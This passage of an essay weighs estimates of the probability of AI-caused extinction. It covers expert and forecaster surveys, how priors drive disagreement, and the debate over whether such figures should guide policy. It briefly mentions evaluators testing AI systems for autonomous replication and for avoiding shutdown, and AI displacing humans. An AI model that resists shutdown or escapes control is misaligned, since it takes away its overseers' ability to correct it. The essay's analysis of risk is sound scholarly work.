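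The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with or had not understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out, however, that the sceptics had missed an important point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover abilities in AI systems such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown, and its answer in 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

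The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% probable that AI would outperform humans on nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% probability, and the concerned 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

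The institute traced much of this to general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans came. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. These sound like differences in priors, or at least in what each group took to be a similar case. Two people who look at the same history may put AI in different reference classes, much as one of Goodman's observers put the marbles under "red" and the other put the same marbles under S.

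### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Carlsmith reviews and the adversarial collaboration are now more than three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The newest large survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated its questions since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, reports that the group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Their median estimate of the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

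The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give such probabilities in round numbers, and when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. A slightly different sample might therefore have had a noticeably lower median. The low response rate could also have biased the results in either direction. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew names.

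A much more self-selected group gave much higher figures than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted the same question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The survey's designers attribute much of the difference to who chose to attend, but they had also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of free answers.

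MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked about a different event, a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. After each round they saw the others' reasoning and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and five were still above 10% with cost-effective precautions. A single very costly cyberattack would count as a catastrophe, so these figures are not comparable with probabilities of extinction.

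*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% in the title matches the median answer of the AI researchers in 2024. But language models learn from human writing, which now includes a lot of discussion of these surveys, so their agreement is probably not independent evidence about the risk.

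### Evidence, priors or error

Estimates can differ because of different evidence, different priors or mistakes, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone. In the toy case, suppose Ann uses λ = 2 and a starting value of 1/2, so her probability after ten safe trials is 8.3%. Ben says 25%. He may have seen the same ten trials and used λ = 10. He may have used Ann's λ but heard about only two of the trials, which gives 1/4. Or he may have used Ann's λ and all ten trials but wrongly recorded two of them as catastrophes, which gives 3/12. Ann should tell him about the other eight trials in the second case and correct his records in the third, but in the first she has nothing to correct.

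Carnap's result shows only that different priors are always a possible explanation for a disagreement. Deciding whether they are the right one takes the sort of work that the Forecasting Research Institute did, and even there some of the evidence was probably not shared, since people cannot convey years of experience in video calls. *Why They Disagree*, a study of how guests on Lex Fridman's podcast argued about AI, divides their disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Only some of these are about probability, and two people who mean different things by "catastrophe" may not disagree at all.

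The probability axioms sometimes expose an inconsistency. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He worried that dividing an argument into many stages leads people to underestimate the probability of its conclusion. If both figures describe the same event, at least one has to change. Carlsmith also notes in his summary that another reviewer may have misread a premise.

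Nobody has a calculation that turns the evidence about AI into one number that every rational person must accept. Pooling opinions does not produce such a number either. The arithmetic mean of the two final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The evidence about AI does not determine which of these two means to use.

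Some probabilities of catastrophe are still less defensible than others. Kokotajlo's example shows that some sets of numbers are inconsistent, and others would commit a person to expectations nobody would defend, such as a 90% probability of a catastrophe in the next ten trials after ten safe ones. Evidence can also change the probability. In the toy case, ten safe trials lowered it from 50% to between 4.5% and 25%. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended far apart on the risk by 2100, but both named findings that would change their minds. The sceptics expected to become more worried if evaluators demonstrated dangerous abilities, and the concerned group expected to become less worried if years passed without such a demonstration.

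### Whether governments should use the figures

Such figures already appear in arguments for drastic policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to argue for halting the race to build superintelligence. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Newspaper articles followed, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) replied that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to the claim, but has no data behind it.

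Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had already given the fullest argument for this view. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- Past observations can support it, as an insurer's records support an estimate of the risk of a car accident. AI extinction has no such reference class. Past extinctions of animals, for instance, tell us nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
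- A reliable theory can support it. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which nobody has a comparable model.
- The forecaster's record can support it. But a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something so different.

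Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we could not tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So if one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, we cannot tell from their records whom to believe.

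Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates vary widely even among people who have studied the subject. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The experts' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's guess is not one. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to forecasts of definite AI milestones. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

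Carnap did not find a single correct confirmation function. If there were one, a government could defend a probability of AI catastrophe by showing its calculation, as it can for an asteroid impact. No such calculation exists for AI, so a minister who puts the probability at 10% has to explain why a citizen who puts it at 0.1% should defer to the minister's estimate.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that everyone who takes a position on AI policy relies on probabilities, stated or not. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, so one can ask how large the increase would be and which range they mean. People understand words such as "negligible" very differently, so these words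 hide such assumptions. She also thinks changes in an estimate are useful in themselves. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a probability of 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some newspapers were still predicting that it would not happen. This example supports the case for forecasting, but it concerns an event with daily news and a quick answer, which AI extinction does not have.

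Hickman's best example supports her case in a way she may not have intended, by showing that stating probabilities as numbers can expose an inconsistency. One person puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% probability and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times this person's initial estimate of the total risk. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, and to keep the other two they must raise their initial estimate to at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying".

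Another objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and policies should be worthwhile whether the risk is high or negligible. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof, but that is a principle about government, not a finding about the size of the risk. People who accept the principle may still weigh it differently against a possible catastrophe.

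A range of probabilities settles some decisions and leaves others open. In the toy case, suppose that a precaution would certainly prevent a loss of 100. If it costs 2, it is worth buying at every probability in the table. If it costs 10, only the person with λ = 10 should buy it. Fixed limits create the same difficulty. According to IDM, many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The probability for the next system is above 10% with λ = 10 and below it with λ = 2. In the adversarial collaboration, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 would be worth buying for both groups, since the expected loss is 1.2 even at the sceptics' final probability of 0.12%. If the precaution cost 10, it would be worth buying only for the concerned group. If people count extinction as an almost infinite loss, every precaution is worth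 buying, however small the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager and think it is a reason to distrust such calculations.

People may also agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both hold that view.

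Few precautions would remove the whole risk, so a government needs to know how much each one would reduce it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is especially hard for AI. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody does anything, then ask how much a space mission would help. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may therefore disagree about whether a given law would lower it.
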